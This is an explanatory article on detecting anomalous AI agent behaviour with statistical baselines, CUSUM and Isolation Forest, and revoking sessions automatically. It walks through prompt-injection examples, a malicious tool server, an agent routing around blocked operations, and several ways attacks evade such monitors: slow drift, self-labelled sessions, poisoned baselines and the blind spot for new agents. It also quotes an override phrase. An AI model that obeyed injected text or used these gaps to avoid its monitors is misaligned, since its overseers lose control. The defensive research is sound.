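# Detecting anomalous AI agent behaviour with statistical baselines and Isolation Forest, and revoking sessions automatically

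## Agents, tool calls and the idea of a behavioural baseline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a database query or an email sender. Its operator can record these calls, learn from past records what the agent usually does, and measure how far each new run departs from that. This technique is called anomaly detection, and computer security has used it since the 1980s. One method, Isolation Forest, scores a run by how few random splits separate it from the rest. When the score is high enough, a monitor can cut off the agent's access without waiting for a person to look.

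### What the log contains

A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside function. A session is one bounded run of the agent under one set of credentials, meaning the keys or tokens that prove its identity to the tools. The time-stamped record of a session's tool calls, with their arguments and results, is a trace. Here is an invented one, from a customer-support agent that reads tickets, looks up orders and sends replies:

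| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | read_ticket | ticket 7731 | "Where is my order 5520?" |
| 10:02:14 | lookup_order | order 5520 | shipped, due Thursday |
| 10:02:19 | send_reply | ticket 7731, text of the reply | sent |
| 10:02:25 | read_ticket | ticket 7732 | "Can I change the address on 5533?" |
| 10:02:28 | lookup_order | order 5533 | not yet shipped |
| 10:02:33 | send_reply | ticket 7732, text of the reply | sent |

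A monitor can extract two kinds of features from these calls. Metadata features describe the calls without using their text. Here they include the number of tools (three), the number and timing of calls (six in 22 seconds), their order (always read, look up, reply) and the length of the results. Content features come from the text of the arguments and results, such as whether a reply contains a street address.

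Many real logs hold much less text than the table does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for monitoring data, recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and requires the type of error if the call failed. Recording arguments and results is opt-in, and the draft marks both as possibly sensitive. A team that keeps the default settings can therefore compute most metadata features but hardly any content features. The draft also has no field for the length of a result, so a team that wants it must measure it separately. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, provides a conversation identifier that a monitor can use to group scattered records into one session.

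Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and a client inside the agent's application calls them. Older versions of the standard had their own sessions, but the project that maintains it, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed them in July 2026, and each request is now independent of the others. An operator who wants to score sessions has to define them another way, for instance as the period during which a credential is valid. Since the same release, each request sent over HTTP also carries the tool's name in a header, which helps monitoring because a gateway (a server through which all the calls pass) can read the name without opening the message. In a post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) also documented standard names for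 trace identifiers, so that one trace can follow a call from the agent's application to the tool server and any systems that server calls.

### How an agent's behaviour can go wrong

Five kinds of problems matter for the support agent: instructions planted in what it reads, false information from a tool, stolen credentials, a loop or other fault, and actions that go beyond its task. A loop of tool calls always changes the metadata, while the other problems change it only in some cases.

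Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a customer who writes a support ticket asking the agent to collect the logs from every data warehouse it can reach, compress them and upload them to an outside address. The text can also arrive through a tool. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email search that returns a message with an order to delete a project folder. An agent that obeyed either instruction would call tools that the support agent never uses, and a monitor could detect this from tool names alone. But if a ticket persuades the agent to promise a refund, the sequence of tool calls is still read, look up, reply, and only the wording of the reply differs.

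False information from a tool can be harder to detect, because it doesn't have to contain an instruction. Suppose someone alters the order database so that order 5520 appears as returned. The agent looks it up as usual and sends a wrong reply. If the operator records tool results, the trace will include the false entry, but nothing will mark it as false. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents an anomaly detector for agents, names tool responses and the user's prompt as the two primary sources of anomalies. The tool itself may also be hostile. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every outgoing message to attackers. The copying happened inside the server, so an agent's record of its "send" calls could have looked normal.

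Detecting the use of stolen credentials depends largely on where calls are logged. If a thief uses the support agent's database key from another machine, the agent's application won't log the calls. A log kept at a gateway or at the database would include them, but a patient thief could make them harder to detect by looking up orders at the agent's usual pace.

Loops are easier to detect because they raise the call count whatever their cause, as when an agent looks up the same order 400 times. Zhang and colleagues list unbounded loops and "tool-call storms" among the threats to applications built on language models. Other faults vary in how easy they are to detect. A database that is down produces error codes, but if it returns the wrong customer's record, the result looks ordinary. Errico and colleagues report a fault of roughly this second kind, a bug in the MCP server of the software company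 Asana that exposed data across customers.

The last kind of trouble involves no attacker. Errico and colleagues call the agent an "inadvertent adversary" when it issues well-formed calls and follows its policies, yet chains the calls in a way that discloses data or gets around a safeguard. Such an agent may keep trying a blocked operation by other routes, which would probably show up as extra calls and errors. It may also read a customer's whole order history when it needs only one order. If it has done so since its first day, the baseline includes that habit, so the monitor won't detect it as a deviation.

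Sources disagree about how much the call record can reveal. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues for monitoring it because a compromised agent may stay available and produce plausible routine output while its sequence of tool calls is anomalous. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detection from explicit signals in the execution from monitoring that also considers the context, because some behaviour is anomalous only relative to the task. The refund promise requires the second approach, since a monitor limited to metadata cannot distinguish it from an honest reply.

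### Signatures and deviations

The two basic ways to detect an intrusion are by signature and by deviation. Signature detection compares activity with patterns of known attacks, so it catches only attacks that someone has already described. For the support agent, a signature might be a rule that flags any ticket containing "ignore previous instructions". Deviation detection assumes that an unknown attack will make the system behave differently from usual. It might flag a session with nine order lookups for one ticket. This method needs no list of known attacks, but it raises alarms about anything unusual, including a session for a customer who really did place nine orders.

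According to *Hodoscope* (2026), people mostly monitor agents by writing rules or by prompting a language model to check for failures they have thought of. Its tool instead flags behaviour that is more common in one group of agent runs than in others, for a human to review.

The second approach goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which set out a model independent of any particular platform or weakness. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) cites it alongside IDES, which kept a statistical profile of each user and raised an alarm when someone departed from their usual behaviour. Such profiles adapt slowly as people's habits change, and they flag abrupt changes.

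Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to programs instead of users, and their experiment is the closest precedent for tool-call monitoring. They recorded the order of a running program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They ignored the calls' arguments and timing. For each call in a normal run, the method stores which calls came one, two and three places later. In one example, the normal run is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. If the fourth call in a new run is open instead of mmap, the new run contains four pairs of calls that are missing from the store. A run of *L* calls, checked *k* places ahead, has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, or 18 for *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

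The record of normal behaviour for sendmail, a Unix mail program, came from 112 artificial messages that together produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record had only about 1,500 entries, and further normal runs added almost nothing. In tests with a window of 11 calls, successful intrusions produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 5.3%. A mail-forwarding loop, which was an error and involved no attacker, produced 2.3%.

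Those figures overlap. The loop scored higher than three of the seven successful intrusions, including an attack on the printing program lpr that reached 2.2%, so any single cut-off low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop. The researchers reported the percentages without choosing a cut-off, though they noted that a real system would need one. They also used artificial mail, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate on a busy server. They expected to miss an intruder who uses another person's account, as with stolen credentials.

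Their method relies on the order of calls being locally consistent, which they thought likely because the code of most programs is static. Agents lack that property. As Errico and colleagues point out, nobody can determine beforehand exactly which tools an agent will call in which order, and agents are useful in large part because they can try something else after an error. A support agent with three tools may still be consistent enough for the method to work. The assumption seems much less likely to hold for a general assistant with fifty tools, and only experiments can show how well the method works on agents.

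The same line of work also led to an early automatic response. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest) describes pH, a system that monitors every running process and delays or aborts system calls when it detects an anomaly.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

The basic trade-off, according to Forrest and colleagues, is that too narrow a definition of normal causes many false positives, and too broad a definition lets some unacceptable activity through. A table with invented numbers illustrates the standard measures. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 sessions of the support agent, and investigators later establish which were bad, meaning compromised or misbehaving.

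| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign sessions | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad: 50/1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags: 40/50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that the monitor flags: 19/950, or 2%.
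- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are in fact bad: 40/59, or about 68%.

The last two are easy to confuse. In this table the false-positive rate is 2%, but 32% of the alarms (19 of 59) are false. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls as attacks become rarer even if the detector stays the same.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 50 bad and 950 benign sessions in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If the monitor outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", the bad session ranks higher in 40 × 931 = 37,240 pairs and the two tie in 10,070, so the AUROC is (37,240 + 5,035)/47,500 = 0.89. If the flags came from finer scores that separated the tied sessions,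 the AUROC could be anything from 0.78 to 0.996 with the same 59 alarms. An operator therefore can't work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off in use.

### From the record to revocation

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, recommends that operators learn a baseline for each deployment from the mix of tools, the call rates, the arguments and the cost, and that they revoke short-lived credentials when an anomaly appears. It offers this as advice and not as the result of a test. Spelled out, a monitor of this kind works in five steps:

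1. Record. The agent's application, or a gateway in front of the tools, writes a trace of each session.
2. Features. The monitor turns each trace into a row of numbers, such as calls per minute or the share of calls that go to each tool. The rows from past sessions supply the behavioural baseline, a statistical description of the agent's usual activity.
3. Score. A method such as Isolation Forest gives each new session an anomaly score, a number that ranks sessions by how unusual they are. The score is not a probability of attack.
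4. Threshold. The operator picks the score above which the monitor acts, normally with the help of a calibration set, which consists of benign sessions kept out of the training data.
5. Revocation. Above the threshold, the monitor ends the session's authority to act, either by invalidating its credentials or by refusing its requests.

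## Building a statistical baseline from tool calls

A monitor computes a row of numbers, called a feature vector, from each trace. It can do this, and build a baseline from past vectors, without access to the language model. Operators often can't obtain an agent's full prompts or internal reasoning, so *TraceAegis*, for example, uses only each tool's input, output and place in the sequence, which a gateway can log.

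### From trace to feature vector

The support agent's trace shown earlier covers two tickets and six calls. Suppose the session continues with a third ticket, from a customer who asks about three orders, and one of the lookups times out:

| Time | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:39 | read_ticket | question about orders 5541, 5542 and 5543 |
| 10:02:43 | lookup_order | 5541 shipped |
| 10:02:46 | lookup_order | error: timed out |
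| 10:02:56 | lookup_order | 5542 shipped |
| 10:02:59 | lookup_order | 5543 not yet shipped |
| 10:03:05 | send_reply | sent |

The session now has 12 calls over 54 seconds.

The operator has to choose a time window before computing anything. A monitor that computes features once per session can't act until the session is over, and long sessions hide short bursts: an hour at 12 calls a minute with a single minute at 30 still averages 12.3. Short windows avoid both problems, but they hold few calls, so their features vary more by chance. Here, a one-minute window that opens with the first call holds all 12 calls and gives this vector:

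| Feature | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | calls in the window | 12 |
| Distinct tools | read_ticket, lookup_order, send_reply | 3 |
| Entropy of the tool mix | from shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 1.5 bits |
| Median gap between calls | middle value of the 11 gaps | 5 seconds |
| Error rate | 1 failed call out of 12 | 8.3% |
| Data volume | total length of the results (invented) | 2,400 characters |
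| Repeated lookups | lookups followed directly by another lookup, 3 of 6 | 50% |

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its calls over its tools. If *p* is a tool's share of the calls, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all tools. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, this is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. An agent that uses only one tool has an entropy of 0, and one that uses three tools equally has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Entropy therefore falls when an agent gets stuck in a loop and rises when it starts trying every tool it can reach.

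The last row is one entry from a larger table of tool-to-tool transitions. *EATS* (2026), which presents a medical agent, defines each entry as the share of calls to one tool that are followed by a call to a given second tool. The table has nine entries for three tools but 2,500 for fifty. A session of 12 calls has only 11 transitions, so most of the 2,500 entries would be empty.

One solution is to reduce the table to a single number, the average surprise. A transition with baseline probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p*. Suppose that in past sessions a lookup followed 90% of ticket reads, a reply followed 90% of lookups and another lookup followed the other 10%, and a new ticket followed every reply. The usual steps have a surprise of 0.15 bits or zero, and each repeated lookup has a surprise of 3.3 bits. The session above averages 0.99 bits per transition, against 0.11 for a session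 of the same length that only reads, looks up and replies. An unseen transition would have infinite surprise, so the monitor has to assign it some small probability.

Monitors can also compute features for each call. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each call by its tool name, a number derived from a hash of its arguments, and the length of the response, capped at 10,000 characters. In Zavrak's tests, these metadata features detected attacks poorly on their own. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) recorded the logarithm of each step's latency but left it out of the final configuration because latency depends on the machine.

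### The robust z-score

The simplest way to score a feature is to measure how far it lies from its usual value, in units of its usual spread. The robust z-score does this with medians:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of past values from their median. If five past windows had 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 calls, the median is 12, the distances are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 3, and the MAD is 2. A new window with 30 calls scores (30 − 12) / (1.4826 × 2), or about 6.1. A common rule flags scores above 3, which here means more than about 20.9 calls a minute.

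The operator can't tell from the score why the rate went up. A quarter-end batch job that has the support agent close old tickets at 30 calls a minute would score 6.1, the same as a hijacked agent copying out orders at that pace, because only the rate changes between windows in the formula. More features help if the two cases differ in another way, such as the tool mix. Otherwise the operator needs information from outside the trace, such as a schedule of planned jobs.

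The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) defines the MAD without it, as here. For other distributions, it cites a replacement factor of one divided by the distribution's 75th percentile. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found more false positives on battery data with 1.4826 than with a factor computed from the 75th percentile. Some authors include the factor in the MAD, so combining formulas from two sources can apply it twice.

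Tool-call features are often far from normally distributed. Most of the support agent's windows probably contain no errors, so the median and MAD of the error rate are both zero, and scoring a window with even one timed-out lookup means dividing by zero. Setting a minimum value for the denominator fixes this, as does counting errors over a longer period.

Data volume has the opposite problem, because a few legitimate results are very large. *agentnorm*, an open-source Python package for monitoring agents, includes its maker's own test on 2,400 synthetic runs, each with one inflated result. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, its detectors caught a result 10 times its usual size in only 4.8% of runs, and one 100 times its usual size in 69%. Such a monitor would usually miss an agent that leaks data in moderate amounts.

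### Small shifts that last

A single-window rule also misses a change that is small but permanent. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each window:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* absorbs ordinary variation, and the zero floor stops quiet periods from pushing S negative, which would delay a later alarm. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, suppose the support agent settles at about 16.4 calls a minute, a steady z of 1.5. S then rises from zero by 1 each window and triggers the alarm at the fifth. A three-sigma rule would never fire at this rate because z stays below 3.

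A textbook chapter on quality control, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, advises setting *k* to half the shift one wants to detect. Its version alarms only when S exceeds *h*, which would delay the alarm above to the sixth window. The chapter also gives average waiting times for random data, with one sum watching for rises and another for falls:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma rule: windows until alarm | CUSUM: windows until alarm |
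|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast, with fewer false alarms, but it is slightly slower to detect large jumps. According to the chapter, people often run both rules together for this reason.

A run of 465 one-minute windows lasts just under eight hours, so even in ideal conditions each feature of each agent would produce about one false alarm per eight hours of activity. Real conditions are worse than the table assumes. It treats the mean and spread as known and the windows as independent, but busy minutes at a support desk tend to follow one another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for language models, a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones may be a better target for detection.

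CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey trained a monitor only on healthy agent runs to predict the next step's telemetry, then fed its prediction errors into a CUSUM. Over 1,002 runs with injected failures, such as loops and failing tools, its detection rate was 0.40 higher than that of a distance measure without memory when the failure lasted at least nine steps, but only 0.09 higher when it lasted three or fewer. These failures were faults, not attacks, but CUSUM accumulates evidence the same way for both. The support agent's session above ends inside its first window, so an operator using CUSUM on it would have to carry S over from one session to the next or update S after every call.

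### Do agents have habits to learn?

Baselines assume that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. NHIMG's *What should organisations do when agent tool calls stay valid*, a guidance page for security teams, cautions against relying too much on baselines modelled on people, because agents "do not have stable personal habits" and their access patterns can change by design. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a field security chief at the vendor Exabeam, argues that most employees keep regular hours and use the same few applications, so a login at 3 am may be suspicious, but an agent may legitimately work all night and contact dozens of services within seconds.

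Both sources still see a use for baselines. The Exabeam author, who works for a security vendor, wants organisations to judge whether behaviour is unusual for that specific agent, and NHIMG recommends comparing an odd call with the agent's past pattern for the same task. The disagreement is about how varied an agent's work can be before its history stops being informative. The three-tool support agent may have a regular pattern of calls even if a fifty-tool assistant does not.

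*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures the repeatability of tool calls most directly. Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 traces. He or she scored the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "read, look up, reply" and "read, look up, look up, reply" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87. Arguments were less repeatable, at 0.69 on a separate measure of overlap, and the wording of final answers almost never matched.

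The results also support the argument that narrow agents use tools in regular patterns. The tools and their order had a similarity of 0.89 on clearly specified tasks and 0.79 on deliberately vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Similarity also varied by model, with 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yagubyan also found that tasks with consistent tool sequences had more correct runs (90% against 61%), while variation in arguments had no clear relation to correctness. This is some reason to prefer features based on tool order to those based on exact arguments for detecting faults, but not for detecting attacks, because the experiment didn't include any.

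In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) studied how predictable an agent's next tool call is, in order to call the language model less often. Their agent made 6,014 tool calls in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Without any context, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous call reduced it to 2.52 bits, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four equally likely tools. After the action "go to", the agent looked around 88.7% of the time.

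So agents have regularities that a baseline can capture, at least in the order of their calls. It is less clear how much this helps a deployed monitor. Yagubyan repeated identical requests using simulated tools and models that are now old. A real support agent's tickets differ, so its behaviour should vary more than one would infer from the 0.87 figure. Jia and Li used a benchmark with a fixed set of actions. Neither study tested whether the regularities last over months of deployment, as a monitor would need them to.

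### One baseline per agent, per task or for everyone

Pooling all agents into one baseline gives the most data, but it can hide anomalies in an individual agent's behaviour. For example, combining the support agent's five earlier windows (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 calls) with five from a coding agent (37, 38, 40, 42 and 43) gives a median of 26 and a MAD of 14. If the support agent jumps to 30 calls a minute, it scores 0.2 against this pooled baseline, compared with 6.1 against its own history.

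A baseline per agent avoids this, though it still mixes tasks if the agent has several. Different tasks use different subsets of tools, as Zavrak points out, so a rare but legitimate task can look anomalous beside a common one. With a baseline per task, the end-of-quarter batch job would have its own median of around 30 and would score near zero. But the job runs only four times a year, so it would take years to learn how much its runs vary. The task label also has to come from a trusted source, such as the job scheduler. If the agent could label its own sessions, a hijacked agent could label its session a batch job and get a higher allowance.

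The choice of features is also specific to the agent. Amazon's cloud division gives advice on this in AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, which also covers how to contain an agent after an alarm. It starts from five general categories: the rate of API calls, the volume of data accessed, the frequency of decisions, the error rate and the use of resources. From these, operators should pick measurements that make sense for each agent:

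| Agent | Suggested metrics |
|---|---|
| Customer support | outbound email volume, retrievals across customers |
| Coding | rate of commits, commands executed |
| Data analysis | query volume, joins across tables |

AWS reasons that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections when normal patterns differ this much. It offers no measurements to support this, though the pooled example above shows how the problem arises. Counting retrievals across customers is harder than it looks, because it requires knowing whose record each call touched. That usually means reading the arguments, which the default logging settings described earlier leave out. The count may still be worth collecting for the support agent, because looking up 12 orders a minute is normal, but looking them up for 12 unrelated customers during a single ticket is alarming.

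### New agents with no history

A new agent has no baseline, and a monitor that doesn't account for this will flag nearly everything the agent does. On a live deployment, *agentnorm*'s detectors, fitted on one population of agents, flagged 100% of known-benign runs from an agent they had not seen before. The detector for unfamiliar tools caused most of these false alarms, since every tool was unfamiliar, and the detector for call rate flagged 54% of the runs. The detectors for data volume, tool order and access to other customers' data flagged none.

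The package now treats each quantity in one of three ways:

- It pools data volume, tool order and tool novelty, so a newcomer starts from the pattern of the whole population.
- It checks access to customers' data against a rule about who may see what, which needs no history.
- It switches off the call-rate detector until the agent has a history, because an agent that makes three calls per run isn't comparable with one that makes forty.

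Pooling usually means taking a weighted average that shifts towards the agent's own data as they accumulate. For example, if the population averages 12 calls a minute and is weighted as 20 windows, an agent with five windows averaging 20 calls a minute gets an estimate of (20 × 12 + 5 × 20) / 25 = 13.6. After 100 windows at the same average, its estimate would be 18.7.

After the fix, the same test flagged no benign runs, but the monitor misses some anomalies until it has a baseline. In a synthetic test with a version of an agent that the monitor had never seen, *agentnorm* caught none of 1,000 runs with planted bursts or extra calls. An attacker could exploit this gap on an agent's first day, so new agents arguably need tighter permissions until they have a baseline. The evidence for the package is also limited, as its maker acknowledges. The attacks were generated by software, and the test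 on real traffic covered one deployment and tens of runs.

The waiting period can be long because the package splits its false-positive budget among five detectors. Five detectors that each flag 1% of clean runs could together flag up to 5%, so with an overall budget of 1%, each gets 0.2%, or one run in 500. The package warns that fewer than 500 calibration runs can't support such a threshold. A support agent could reach that number in a day or two, but an agent that writes a weekly report would need almost ten years.

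### Changes of model, prompt or tools

An agent's baseline can also go out of date when the system changes. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a deployed system may drift in the prompts it receives, its model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback or refusal policy. Operators make many of these changes on purpose. *EATS* compares the medical agent before and after a design change that gave it evidence about how reliable its tools were on each case. The share of one tool's calls that led to a second, confirming tool fell from 0.29 to 0.16, and the share that led back to the same tool rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Nothing was wrong with the new agent, but a monitor using the old transition table would have recorded a large shift.

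Replacing the model can make a baseline unusable. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs with Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.527) and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the problem was the old baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for dialogues without tool calls. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one and 1 of 18 on the other.

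The sensible response is to tie each baseline to a version of the agent and start a new baseline when the model, prompt or tool set changes, as *agentnorm* does. Dubey's monitor takes only 1.7 seconds to fit, but collecting enough healthy runs of the new version takes longer, and an operator who ships a new prompt every week may never have enough. Replaying old tasks through the new version before release could help, although test traffic may differ from real traffic.

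This only works if the operator knows about the change, but a provider can alter a hosted model without renaming it. The package therefore includes a check that sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and tests whether the style of the answers has changed. On recorded outputs from three pairs of models, the check detected the difference in 59% to 100% of trials with 20 prompts, and in all trials with 50.

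### Retraining on data that contains bad sessions

Even without a new version, an agent's work changes gradually, so operators retrain the baseline on recent sessions. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they produce fewer false positives than static thresholds. But an adaptive baseline can also adapt to a gradual attack. Suppose the operator retrains every week on the previous week's sessions, and someone who controls the support agent raises its rate by one call a minute each week. With a MAD of 2, each increase scores only about 0.34. After 18 weeks, the agent makes 30 calls a minute and still looks normal.

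Keeping the original baseline alongside the adaptive one would expose this. Against the original, the second week's 14 calls a minute have a z-score of 0.67, and the earlier CUSUM raises an alarm at the 29th window. But legitimate growth in the number of tickets raises the same alarm, so someone has to investigate the cause.

A rise in the share of flagged sessions could also trigger retraining, but checking that share constantly creates false alarms. The maker of *agentnorm* simulated streams of 10,000 runs in which the true share stayed at 1%. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, repeated after every run, wrongly reported a rise in 35% of the streams. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3%, but it was slower. When the share doubled after 1,000 clean runs, this test typically needed another 1,460 runs to detect the increase.

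Some training data will contain undetected bad sessions, and how much they distort the baseline depends on the method. Suppose one of the five windows in the earlier example was really a burst of 150 calls, making the data 9, 10, 12, 14 and 150. The mean rises from 12 to 39 and the standard deviation from 2.5 to 62. An ordinary z-score, which uses those two numbers, now puts a new window of 30 calls slightly below average and gives the burst itself a score of only 1.8. The median and the MAD are still 12 and 2, so the robust score for 30 calls is still 6.1.

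Outliers can distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it, an effect Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) call masking in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*. They measure resistance to masking by the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data whose replacement can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown value is practically zero for the mean and standard deviation of a large sample, and about 50%, the best possible value, for the median and the MAD.

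Other parts of a baseline lack this protection. A list of every tool or transition seen in training, like the store of call pairs that Forrest and colleagues used for Unix programs, accepts anything that occurred even once. If one attack in the training data goes undetected, its steps will always count as normal. Requiring a transition to appear in several unrelated sessions would make it harder for an attack to add its steps to the list. A threshold set at the highest score in the calibration set is just as fragile, because one bad session in that set can raise the threshold above the score of every later attack.

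Deleting all unusual sessions before training is risky. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating outliers instead of simply removing them, since they may be correct observations of something rare. For example, an operator who removes the end-of-quarter batch job from the training data as an outlier will get the same false alarm next quarter.

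## How Isolation Forest scores a session

Isolation Forest gives a session's whole feature vector a single anomaly score. A robust z-score measures only one feature at a time, so a monitor with seven features would have to combine seven scores. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) and published a longer account in 2012. It measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest, whereas most earlier methods built a profile of normal data and looked for points that didn't fit it. It needs no labels, so an operator can train it on past sessions without knowing which were bad.

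### Building the trees

The method builds many trees, each from a small random sample of the training sessions:

1. Draw a random sample of sessions.
2. Pick one feature at random, and a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Send the sessions below the cut down one branch and the rest down another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch, using the lowest and highest values in that branch. Stop when a session stands alone, when the remaining sessions are identical, or when the tree reaches its depth limit.

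The original settings are 256 sessions per tree and 100 trees. Two common implementations of *IsolationForest*, scikit-learn for Python and Weka for Java, use these as defaults. If there are fewer than 256 training sessions, scikit-learn uses all of them in every tree. It limits each tree's depth to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, rounded up, which is 8 cuts for 256 sessions.

To score a new session, the monitor sends it down every tree and counts the cuts it passes in each. This count is the path length. An unusual session tends to have a shorter path because it takes fewer cuts to separate it from other sessions. A single tree is noisy, so the monitor averages the path length over the forest.

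Suppose five sessions are scored on one feature, their call rate, and the rates are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 calls a minute. The first cut falls at random between 4 and 40, a range of 36. Any cut in the 34-wide gap between 6 and 40 isolates the fastest session, so the first cut does this with probability 34/36, or 94%. The first cut isolates the session with 4 calls a minute with probability 1/36, and no cut can separate the two sessions with 5.

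### From path length to score

Path lengths grow with the size of the sample, so the method divides the average path length, E[h], by the length one would expect in a tree of *n* sessions, c(n):

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i, which is close to ln(i) + 0.577. The formula for c(n) comes from the theory of binary search trees, which have the same structure as isolation trees. It gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in such a tree, as *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explains.

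For five sessions, H(4) is 2.083 and c(5) is 4.167 − 1.6, or 2.57. Averaging over every way the cuts could fall gives these scores:

| Calls per minute | Average path length | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.52 |
| 5 (both sessions) | 3.97 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

When several training sessions share the last branch, the method adds to the path length the average number of further cuts that a group of that size would need. For the two identical sessions, it adds c(2) = 1.

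With the default 256 sessions, c(n) is about 10.2. A session with an average path of 4 cuts scores 2^(−4/10.2), or 0.76, and one with an average path of 12 scores 0.44. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper in which 4 random cuts isolated an anomaly and 12 isolated a normal point. The correction allows a path of 12 despite the limit of 8, because a session that reaches the limit in a group of 11 gets 8 + c(11), which is 12.0.

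A score of 0.5 means that the path is exactly as long as expected. The score can't reach 1 because every session passes at least one cut. In a tree of 256 sessions, a path of one cut scores 0.93.

Because the cuts are random, two forests trained on the same sessions give slightly different scores. If the path length varies by two or three cuts from tree to tree, the average over 100 trees varies by 0.2 or 0.3 cuts, which moves the score by about 0.01. That could decide whether a session near the threshold keeps its credentials, though it hardly matters in a report that a person reads. Adding trees reduces this variation. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate.

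Scoring a session takes little computation. With the default settings, a session passes at most 8 cuts in each of 100 trees, so a gateway can score it with at most 800 comparisons. Each tree has at most 511 nodes, however many past sessions the operator has stored.

### Masking, swamping and small samples

Large samples can make Isolation Forest worse, although most statistical methods improve with more data. One reason is masking, which works differently here than it does for means and standard deviations. Bad sessions that resemble one another form a cluster, so isolating any one of them takes many cuts.

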